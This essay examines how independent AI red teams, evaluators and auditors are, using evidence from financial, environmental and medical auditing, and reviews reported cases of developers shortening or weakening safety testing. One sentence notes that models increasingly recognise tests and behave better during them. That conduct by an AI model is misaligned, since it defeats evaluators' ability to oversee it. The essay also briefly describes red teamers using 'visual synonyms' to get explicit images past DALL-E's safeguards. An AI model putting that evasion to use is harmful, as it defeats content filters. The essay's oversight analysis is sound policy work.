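# Independent AI Red Teams and the Independence of Internal Audits at AI Companies

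## What do red teams and auditors do, and what makes them independent?

An AI red team is a group of people who deliberately attack or provoke an AI system to find out how it fails. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, run their own red teams and also bring in outside testers. The developers then decide for themselves, based on the results, whether to release the system. But a company with a product to sell may be a poor judge of that product's safety. Accounting and aviation have long used independent auditors and inspectors to address the same concern, and many people now want something similar for AI.

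In late September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document on AI safety. It included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The phrase groups auditors with evaluators, but they do different jobs, and red teams do another. It also groups "independent" with "external", though a tester can be external to a company without being independent of it.

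### Red teams, evaluations and audits

AI companies adopted red-teaming from the military and from cybersecurity. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) describes how people now do it with generative AI, based on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. The organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, and invite them to draw out bad behaviour, mostly by prompting the system by hand or with software. The organisers then analyse the results to fix the system and test later ones.

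Red-teaming is good at discovering problems that people can recognise without a scoring scheme. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. Red teamers found that the voice version of GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the voice of the person speaking to it. Others got sexually explicit pictures past the safeguards of the image generator DALL-E by using "visual synonyms", which are requests for innocent things that look like the forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened those safeguards before it deployed the system. Singh and colleagues fairly object that prompting a finished chatbot is a limited version of traditional red-teaming. Military and security red teams also examine the organisation around their target, because failures often start in routine human practice.

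An evaluation is a test that measures what a system can do or tends to do. The tester gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its answers to learn, for example, how much it could help a hacker or how often it lies. When a red team finds a failure, engineers turn it into a repeatable test that they can run on every later version. However, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise evaluation results much beyond the settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and behave better during them.

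*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. Suppose a developer states that it ran its biology tests on the final version of a model. An evaluator could run some biology tests, but an auditor would ask for the logs, compare the version tested with the version released, interview the staff, perhaps rerun part of the work, and then conclude whether the statement is true. By this definition an audit needs criteria as well as evidence, which may well include evaluations and red-team findings. Brundage and colleagues judged that full audits of frontier developers did not yet exist at the end of 2025, though they count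 a few early reviews as audits at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance.

A red team that finds no failure has not given the system a clean audit, because it looked only where its instructions, skill and time allowed, and only at the version it received. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and a 30% chance that the red team would find such a flaw if it existed. If the team finds nothing, the reader's estimate of the chance of a flaw should drop from 50% to 0.35/0.85, or about 41%. This is only slightly reassuring, and the reader can't do the calculation without some idea of how hard the team looked.

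The version of the model that red teams test matters as much as the effort they put in. Ahmad and colleagues describe a trade-off between testing early and testing the deployed product. Testing an early snapshot without safeguards gives the developer time to act on the findings, but the results don't represent the safety of the product that people will use. Tests of the deployed product do reflect its safety, but people are already using it by then.

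An auditor who only checks documents against a list can pass a company whose system a competent attacker would quickly break, so Brundage and colleagues want adversarial testing at the core of any audit of misuse or security. They also warn of the "expectations gap" known in financial auditing, where the public takes a clean opinion as a guarantee against fraud even though the auditor promised much less.

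### Where the checker stands

People in several different positions can do any of this work. The product team knows the system best and wants it to ship. A central red team works for the same company but answers to managers outside that product. An internal audit team is also paid by the company, but it is separate from management, checks the company's risk controls and reports to the board of directors. A contractor works under an agreement with the developer, usually for a fee. An outside body with no contract, such as a university group, tests whatever the public can use. Among government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that the developers then fixed.

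Organisations do not always fit into one category. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an evaluation nonprofit, works with models that the public cannot use, yet says it takes no payment from AI companies beyond free use of their products.

"External red team" is the term most likely to mislead, because it often means a contractor or a group of individual experts picked by the developer, though it sounds like an outside check. In the process Ahmad and colleagues describe, OpenAI decides who takes part, which version of the model they see, through what interface, with what instructions, and how they write up their findings. OpenAI's staff usually make the first choice of what to test, and they later combine the data and build evaluations from it. The outsiders may know things about medicine, law or regional politics that the company's staff don't, and they can broaden the areas of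 testing. Ahmad and colleagues also claim that external red-teaming strengthens trust by "reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest". That is only partly right, because outsiders have less riding on the launch than employees do, but the company still runs the tests of its own product.

### Five threats to independence

Accountants have had to be precise about independence for longer than anyone in AI. The code of ethics published by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2024) distinguishes two senses of the term. Independence of mind (also called independence in fact) means that nothing improper is influencing the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding ties so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's judgement had been improperly influenced. This imagined third party need not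 be an accountant, but must know enough to weigh the facts impartially.

An auditor's actual independence can differ from how independent they appear. An auditor with ties to a company may still judge it honestly, and one with no visible ties may be hoping for a job there. Outsiders can only observe ties, so rules about independence mostly have to govern appearances.

IESBA sorts the threats into five categories, and each has a ready counterpart in AI.

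*Self-interest* is the threat that a financial or other interest will sway the checker. A red-team member who holds shares in the developer has such an interest, and an unpaid outsider may have one too. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products give it a reason to keep up "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

A *self-review* threat arises when people assess their own earlier work or that of colleagues. Engineers who trained a model to refuse dangerous requests face this threat if they also grade the refusals. So does a consultancy that helps a developer write its safety policy and audits compliance with it a year later.

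*Advocacy* means promoting the client's position so far that objectivity suffers. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to adopt its AI tools. NPR noted that the two companies' press releases did not address the possible conflict. Under the code, one circumstance can create several threats, and this arrangement also creates a self-interest threat.

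*Familiarity* is the threat that a long or close relationship makes the checker too sympathetic. METR has disclosed that it works out of a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. This threat is hard to eliminate. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers.

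*Intimidation* covers actual or perceived pressure, and the code's first example is the threat of dismissal over a disagreement. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. A company can't dismiss an outside assessor from a job, but it can withdraw access. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release but got four. Under the evaluators' own voluntary standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A short deadline suggests that an assessor can insist on very little, though it does not amount to intimidation.

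Under the code, an accountant who finds a threat above an acceptable level must remove its cause, apply safeguards that reduce it, or decline the work. METR deserves credit for disclosing its ties, which no one could discuss otherwise, but disclosure alone doesn't remove them.

To assess the five threats for a particular checker, one can ask who appoints it, who pays it, who grants it access, who can dismiss it, and who controls what it publishes. The table gives the usual answers for each position, but individual arrangements vary, and outsiders rarely see the contracts.

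| Checker | Appoints and pays | Grants access | Can dismiss | Controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | Product managers | Has it already | Product managers | The company |
| Central red team | Senior management | Senior management | Senior management | The company |
| Internal audit | The board, with company money | The company, under the board's mandate | The board | The board |
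| Contractor | The developer | The developer | The developer, by not renewing | The contract |
| Outside body, no contract | Itself, with grants or donations | Nobody; it uses the public product | Its funders | Itself |
| Government institute | The government | The developer, by agreement | The government; the developer can withdraw access | The institute, within the agreement |

The developer, or someone who works for it, appears least often in the row for the outside body with no contract, which is also the checker that sees the least.

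### Finding a fault and reporting it

Brundage and colleagues put the dilemma this way: statements by companies benefit from inside access but lack credibility, while third parties may be free of conflicts but often lack the access to assess the risk. A definition from accounting research makes it possible to weigh the two together. In 1981 Linda DeAngelo defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, list this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field; the other speaks of greater assurance that financial reporting is of high quality. DeAngelo's version has the advantage that it splits into factors:

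quality = P(discovers the fault) × P(reports it, once discovered)

The first factor depends on skill, time and access, and the second largely on independence. The next example has three checkers of an AI system and again uses invented numbers.

| Checker | Discovers | Reports once discovered | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Outsider with public access only | 30% | 95% | 28.5% |
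| Embedded outsider | 60% | 80% | 48% |

The embedded outsider, who works on the developer's premises or systems with non-public information, ranks first despite being neither the best at finding faults nor the most willing to report them. The outsider with public access is the most independent and ranks last. Different numbers would give a different order. The insider falls behind the outsider with public access only if the insider's chance of reporting a fault drops below about 36%. The embedded outsider stays ahead of the insider as long as its own chance of reporting remains above two thirds, which depends a good deal on the terms under which the developer grants access.

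The product also shows which improvements help most. If the outsider reported everything it found, the total would rise by only 1.5 points, whereas ten more points of discovery would add 9.5, so outsiders mostly need access. Insiders mostly need protection, because ten more points of reporting would add eight points and ten more of discovery only five. Even the embedded outsider, the best of the three, leaves plenty of doubt. If it reports nothing, the 50% chance of a problem assumed earlier falls only to about 34%.

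The model is crude in at least two ways. It treats all reports alike, although an insider's report may go no further than a manager while an outsider's may reach the public. It also treats the factors as separate, when they probably affect each other. People who expect to be ignored may stop looking for problems, and a developer that grants deep access gains leverage because it can withdraw that access.

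DeAngelo's theory of independence was about a hold of that second kind. As Simunic and Stein (1986) explain it in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, auditors bid low to win a client and recover the loss through later fees, once they know the client's business and can work more cheaply. They lose those fees if the client leaves, which gives the client bargaining power. But an auditor's other clients may also leave if they learn that it bent its findings for one. Their fees act as a bond for good behaviour, so large firms with many clients should be more independent than small ones. Simunic and Stein called the argument mechanistic and noted that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall in the way it requires. If the argument does hold, it bodes badly for AI, where only a few developers take part in outside assessment and an assessor therefore has few other clients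 to lose.

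## Does depending on the audited company bias an auditor's findings?

According to economic theory, auditors have reasons both to please their clients and to stay honest, so only evidence can show which are stronger. That evidence is hard to gather because someone who reads a favourable report usually can't tell whether the auditor was lenient or the company had nothing to hide. In studies of fields other than AI, a few researchers have overcome this problem by measuring the same thing twice or by comparing auditors who depended on their clients to different degrees.

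### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, who reports to both the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment, run with the regulator, that tested what would happen if factories no longer chose and paid their own auditors.

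The old system had many of the safeguards that reformers often ask for. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so at least some auditors probably skipped some measurements.

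The study covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that qualified for this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to new rules for the audit years 2009 and 2010. Each plant in this half had to accept an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

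Towards the end of the study, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old rules, where the auditors had not been told to expect this. For particulate matter, the dust and soot from boiler chimneys, auditors at these plants had reported 73% of readings at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. In the repeat readings, 19% fell in that range and 59% were over the limit, while the auditors had reported 7% over the limit. An auditor can invent a figure just under the limit at no cost, and it attracts little attention. The table covers all pollutants and is calculated from the study's estimates.

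| Plants | Within the limit according to auditors | Within the limit according to back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The reforms changed how individual firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. But when Duflo and colleagues also corrected for actual pollution using the back-checks, this within-firm effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, though still in the same direction.

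About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. However, the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because honest audits gave them the most reason to fear penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

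The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from changing who pays, because the researchers introduced the reforms as a package and had too few plants to test each part separately. They also doubted that the parts would work alone. Auditors could take a higher fee without doing better work if nobody checked their readings. Back-checks would do less if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency, and random assignment would do little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring.

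The evidence on individual parts of the new rules is weaker. Reported pollution under those rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, though anything else that changed for those plants then could have contributed. Audit firms that had recently been back-checked at a plant under the old rules also reported more accurately at other plants under those rules, which suggests that the threat of checking matters. No comparable evidence isolates the effect of the central fund.

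I would also be careful with the size of the effect because Gujarat's audit market was badly corrupt to begin with, the experiment lasted two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### Customers, payers and sponsors

No other study here combines random assignment with repeat measurements as the Gujarat study does, but several cover much larger markets. In New York State, drivers choose which licensed garage tests their car's emissions, and the state fixes the price, so garages can compete for customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed about 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. After they adjusted for each car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood, one more competitor within 0.2 miles was associated with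 a pass rate 0.09 percentage points higher. About 7% of cars fail, so this is equivalent to passing one in every 80 cars that would otherwise fail.

Garages choose their locations, so this could reflect something else about areas with many garages, but Bennett and colleagues found good evidence against that. Competition had no such effect at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles and have no customers to lose. It raised pass rates for cars built before 2001, whose onboard computers are easier to trick, but had almost no effect on newer ones. New garages, which badly need customers, responded to competition more strongly than established ones. The researchers never observed a mechanic cheating, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation that fits all of these results.

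Each extra competitor has a small effect compared with the total amount of cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from older tests in California, Mexico and New York that inspectors fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

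Big brands hire auditing companies to check their suppliers' factories for child labour, blocked fire exits and similar violations, and sometimes the supplier pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Most factories had several audits, so the study could compare audits of the same factory over time. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand did, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before.

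Nobody randomised who paid, though the company's staff said in interviews that brands nearly always decided this and did not base the decision on a supplier's record. Nobody repeated the inspections either, so the number of violations that auditors missed is unknown. The effect is also modest compared with that of skill. Each additional training course that a team's best-trained member had taken was associated with 0.14 more recorded violations, so about four courses would offset the effect of the supplier paying.

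The 8% figure is much smaller than the effect in Gujarat. The two studies measured different things, but another possible reason is that these factories usually had little choice of auditor. The same company did every audit, and the brand was normally its client even when the supplier paid. If so, being able to choose the auditor may bias findings more than paying for the audit does.

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and most of the big ones charge the borrower. Moody's was already charging bond issuers in the early 1970s, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974, when it switched to charging issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's before it switched, and similar ones afterwards. This comes close to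 isolating the effect of payment because both agencies rated the same bonds, though something else may also have changed in 1974.

Later research reached similar conclusions. Duflo and colleagues describe a study in which Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The gap between their ratings of the same companies widened when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang, who studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (bundles of loans sold to investors). The agency's internal surveillance team judged these more accurately than the team closer to the business, and the size of the disagreement predicted later downgrades. Competition did not help either, as Bennett and colleagues note that ratings rose when a third agency entered the bond market.

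In medicine, the company that makes a drug often pays for the trial or runs it. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews studies that compare such trials with others. It covers 75 papers, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*. Its senior author, Lisa Bero, said in the Sydney Morning Herald's *Big pharma funding biases drug trials in favour of a sponsor's product* (2017) that industry-sponsored trials were "about 30 per cent more likely" to favour the sponsor. Some of the difference may arise because companies sponsor the drugs most likely to work.

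It would not explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their own results less often (risk ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98, from only six papers). Standard checks for bias, which look at how researchers conducted a trial, did not explain the favourable results. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study: the framing of the question, the design, the analysis, the selective reporting of results and the "spin" in the conclusions. A competently run trial can therefore still mislead, for instance because the sponsor compared its drug with a weak alternative.

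### When silence pays

The simplest explanation for all this is that auditors calculate. An auditor who finds a fault and thinks only of its own interests will stay silent when

p × L > q × C

where p is the added chance of losing the client by reporting the fault, L is the value of what the auditor would lose, q is the chance that its silence comes to light, and C is what it would then cost.

Figures from Bennett and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what a garage loses by failing a regular customer's car. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to that garage the following year. Repairs and servicing on one common car cost about $2,200 a year, and garages keep around half of that as gross margin. Failing the car of a regular customer who would otherwise certainly come back costs the garage about 0.11 × $1,100, or $121. A garage that wrongly passes 20 such cars a year protects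 about $2,420.

In 2010, New York revoked the licences of 66 garages and suspended another 109, together about 1.5% of its garages. If a cheating garage faces the same 1.5% risk, cheating is profitable unless the penalty costs it more than about $158,000. If cheats are ten times as likely as the average garage to be caught, that threshold falls to about $16,000. The example leaves out the repair work that a failed test can bring in and any customers lost for more than one year, but it shows how much the incentive to cheat depends on the chance of detection.

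The inequality also helps explain the Gujarat reforms. Random assignment brought p close to zero because a plant couldn't replace an auditor it disliked. Back-checks raised q, and accuracy pay raised C by up to 17,500 rupees per audit.

### Bias the auditor doesn't notice

Many auditors who favour their clients may do so unintentionally. Duflo and colleagues cite Max Bazerman and others, who argue that people deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Someone who wants a conclusion to be true tends to look for reasons to accept it, and to look for flaws in an unwelcome one, without feeling dishonest.

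In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) asked participants to value a company on behalf of either a buyer or a seller. Everyone saw the same information, but their valuations favoured the side they represented. The bias persisted when the researchers asked for private judgements and rewarded accuracy, which suggests that participants believed their own biased figures. These were short exercises with invented roles, and professional auditors have training and standards that might protect them. But auditors also have real clients, whom they may have known for years, and this could strengthen the bias.

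A higher chance of detection or a heavier penalty should change the reports of auditors who misreport deliberately, but it will do less to change those of auditors who are sincerely mistaken, because they don't think they have anything to hide. The Gujarat auditors seem mostly to have misreported deliberately, since it is difficult to invent a dust reading by accident and the same firms reported differently when their incentives changed. Sincere bias is more likely where the evidence is ambiguous, such as in valuing a company or deciding whether a safeguard is adequate. Either explanation could fit the returning factory auditors, since Short and colleagues suggest that familiarity both narrows what auditors notice and makes them friendlier to managers.

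Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't change the auditor's incentives or correct a bias that the auditor doesn't see. It tells readers that they should discount the report, but not by how much. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosure can make things worse. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better look at it, and some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The participants didn't discount the advice enough to offset the added exaggeration.

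### Evidence that auditors resist

The main evidence on the other side comes from financial auditing. Accounting firms used to earn large sums by selling consulting and other services to companies they audited, and critics expected this to make them lenient. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) looked at whether auditors of companies in financial distress had issued a going-concern opinion, a formal warning that the company may not survive. Companies don't want this warning, which can scare off lenders. The researchers found no significant link between an auditor's willingness to issue it and the auditor's fees, either for other services or for the audit itself. They attributed this to auditors having more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than from an angry client.

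This seriously challenges the idea that more money always means more bias, but a going-concern opinion is an unusually visible test. If a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean audit, people will question the auditor's work, so q in the inequality is high. Other accounting judgements are easier to bend unnoticed. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found a link between fees for non-audit services and signs that managers were manipulating reported earnings, although Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) showed that the result depended on how one measured the fees and the manipulation. The fee studies seem mixed, and they only compare auditors who depend more on a client with auditors who depend less, all of them paid by the company they audit.

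Concern for their reputation probably keeps auditors honest to some extent. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also suggest that reputation works better in concentrated markets, where each firm has more to lose, but add that recent American history shows it isn't reliable without regulatory oversight. For example, the auditor of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, had one of the best reputations in the industry.

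But an auditor's reputation suffers only when people learn that an audit failed. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits. Without the fire, people might never have had reason to doubt the certificate.

### When the client controls access

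The percentages in these studies almost certainly don't apply to AI. As far as anyone knows, outside assessors of AI systems don't sell audits below cost, and none of these studies gives a reason to accuse them of inventing results. The direction of the effect is more likely to apply, because it appears in such different fields and because some of the studies rule out the obvious alternative explanations.

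An AI assessor, however, can lose access as well as fees. Its L is the sum of future fees, F, and future access, A, so it stays silent when p × (F + A) > q × C. Refusing payment is worth doing because it sets F to zero, but it leaves A, which may well be larger. An auditor can replace a lost fee with one from another client, whereas only the developer can provide its unreleased model. An evaluation group that loses access to the leading developers' models may find it harder to do useful research, attract staff or persuade its donors to keep funding it. A developer that drops one assessor can often choose another or do without, while a listed company that dismisses its auditor has to find a replacement.

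The chance of catching a lenient assessor also looks low. In principle, back-checks should be easier for AI than for chimneys, since a second team can test an identical copy of the model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day. But the second team would need the same access as the first, which again depends on the developer. If it found a danger that the first team missed, that wouldn't prove leniency, because the first team may have had less time or been less skilled at drawing out what the model can do. This makes it harder to punish an assessor who goes easy on a client, and easier for an assessor to be biased without realizing it.

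The drug trials may be the closest match to how developers use outside red teams today. OpenAI, for example, picks the model version and usually has the first say in what its outside testers examine. A sponsor with that much control over what is tested can influence the findings even if every tester is honest.

The emissions study also suggests that having more assessors may not lead to better assessments. New garages responded most to competition because they had few customers and needed more. New AI assessors competing for access to a handful of developers would be in a similar position, unless someone other than the developer decided which assessors got access.

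## Have business interests biased AI developers' own safety assessments?

Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI developers. The evidence about them comes from their own documents, press reports, a few studies and several lawsuits, and its quality varies a good deal, so each case below is labeled *established*, *reported* or *alleged*. An established case rests on published documents or the company's own account, a reported case on unnamed sources cited by journalists or researchers, and an alleged case on claims that no court has yet tested.

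Business interests could distort what a developer tests, how long and hard it tests, what it publishes, and what result counts as a pass. There is bound to be more evidence of changed thresholds than of skipped tests, because anyone can compare two versions of a policy, but outsiders can't see which tests a company decided not to run.

### What developers test

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers published about their models at release with what others published later. The study scored the detail of each report on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 for no mention to 3 for a test that readers could understand. The 186 release reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations.

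The difference is weaker evidence against developers than it looks. The researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each topic, so those studies naturally had something to report on it, whereas a developer scored zero for every topic its release report left out.

Changes in a company's own reporting over time are better evidence. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Lack of skill can't easily explain why a company would stop reporting tests it already knew how to run.

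The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". But interviewees also said that companies test heavily for hate speech and other sensitive content because such content could damage their reputation. Commercial motives seem to steer testing towards harms that would embarrass the company or its customers, and away from harms that fall on other people.

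The decline in reporting is established, but the only evidence for the motives comes from anonymous interviews. A missing result could also mean that a company ran the test but didn't publish the result. The study also left out dangers such as help with biological weapons, which are the most likely to delay a release.

The best-known case about those dangers concerns fine-tuning, or extra training on specialised data, which can show what someone determined to misuse a model could get out of it. OpenAI had committed to such tests. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, summarising an April 2025 Financial Times investigation, the company had run them only on older, less capable models. Its safety report for o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o and none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and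 that it follows best practice and documents what it does. The results are missing from that report, but it has only been reported, not established, that the tests never took place.

### How long and hard they test

The same investigation is the main source for the claim that OpenAI rushed its tests. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to assess new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that testing had become less thorough. Sources attributed this to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one current tester thought the company should be getting more cautious at this stage, not less.

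OpenAI has confirmed some of this in its *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, an April 2025 report on the tests it ran on those models and their results. OpenAI wrote that METR's evaluation spanned 15 days and used earlier checkpoints, versions saved before a model is final. METR called the time relatively short. It had used only simple software to help the model carry out tasks, and it expected that more effort could draw out better performance, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. More than a year later, SecureBio got four days with Astra. These cases establish that outside testers had short deadlines, but the claim that OpenAI's own staff also had only days has been reported, not established.

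OpenAI answered that automation had made testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Calendar time is indeed a poor measure of effort. If testers have a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw on each working day, their chance of finding it within *t* days is 1 − 0.95^*t*, which is 23% after five days, 54% after 15 and over 99% after six months. Automation that made the testers six times as productive would raise the five-day figure to 79%, but they would have to be about 25 times as productive for five days to match six months.

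Outsiders don't know how large the real speed-up was, so the shorter schedule doesn't prove testing got worse. METR's remark about o3 is stronger evidence, because the testers themselves thought their result might be too low. If OpenAI did cut testing short to keep up with competitors, then business interests affected the assessment.

### What they publish

Companies have released some models without first publishing any account of their safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on how well they kept promises to the US government. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got credit for reporting safety evaluations, although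 several of the others, such as Adobe and Salesforce, don't build frontier models.

These gaps are established, but finding out what a published report leaves out is much harder. Brundage and colleagues point out that readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies report nothing about their environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Florida's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings about ChatGPT, according to his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

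Companies also decide in advance how much they will have to disclose. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises to publish test results for models it deploys. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that the framework contains no promise to alert anyone if a model reaches "Critical", its highest level of danger. OpenAI could therefore keep such a model for internal use, without telling anyone, and still follow its own disclosure rules.

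### Where they set the bar

A developer's safety framework states which test results would require stronger safeguards or a halt. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. In 75% of cases, the developer had weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

Zhu also checked whether readers could learn of each change and its direction from the company's own account of the revision. They could not for 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. The table shows six of the revisions.

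| Framework revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not identifiable from the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 58 of 86 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 24 of 42 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 24 of 32 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 13 of 27 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 54 of 81 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

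Google DeepMind, for example, had set one of its danger levels at AI that was "substantially accelerating" research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. A later version dropped the doubling and referred only to "historical rates", although the company said it had "sharpened" its levels. Researchers can measure a doubling, so removing it left more room to argue about whether an acceleration is substantial.

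These changes are established, but Zhu infers no motive from them. A weaker commitment isn't always a worse one, since companies wrote their early frameworks with little experience and some of the promises may have proved useless. One weakness of the coding is that Zhu made the final decisions alone, with help from Claude models, which one of the companies in the study makes. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they mostly agreed with Zhu about which commitments had become weaker, but agreed much less about which changes the companies had properly announced.

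The most important revision in the table is Anthropic's. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

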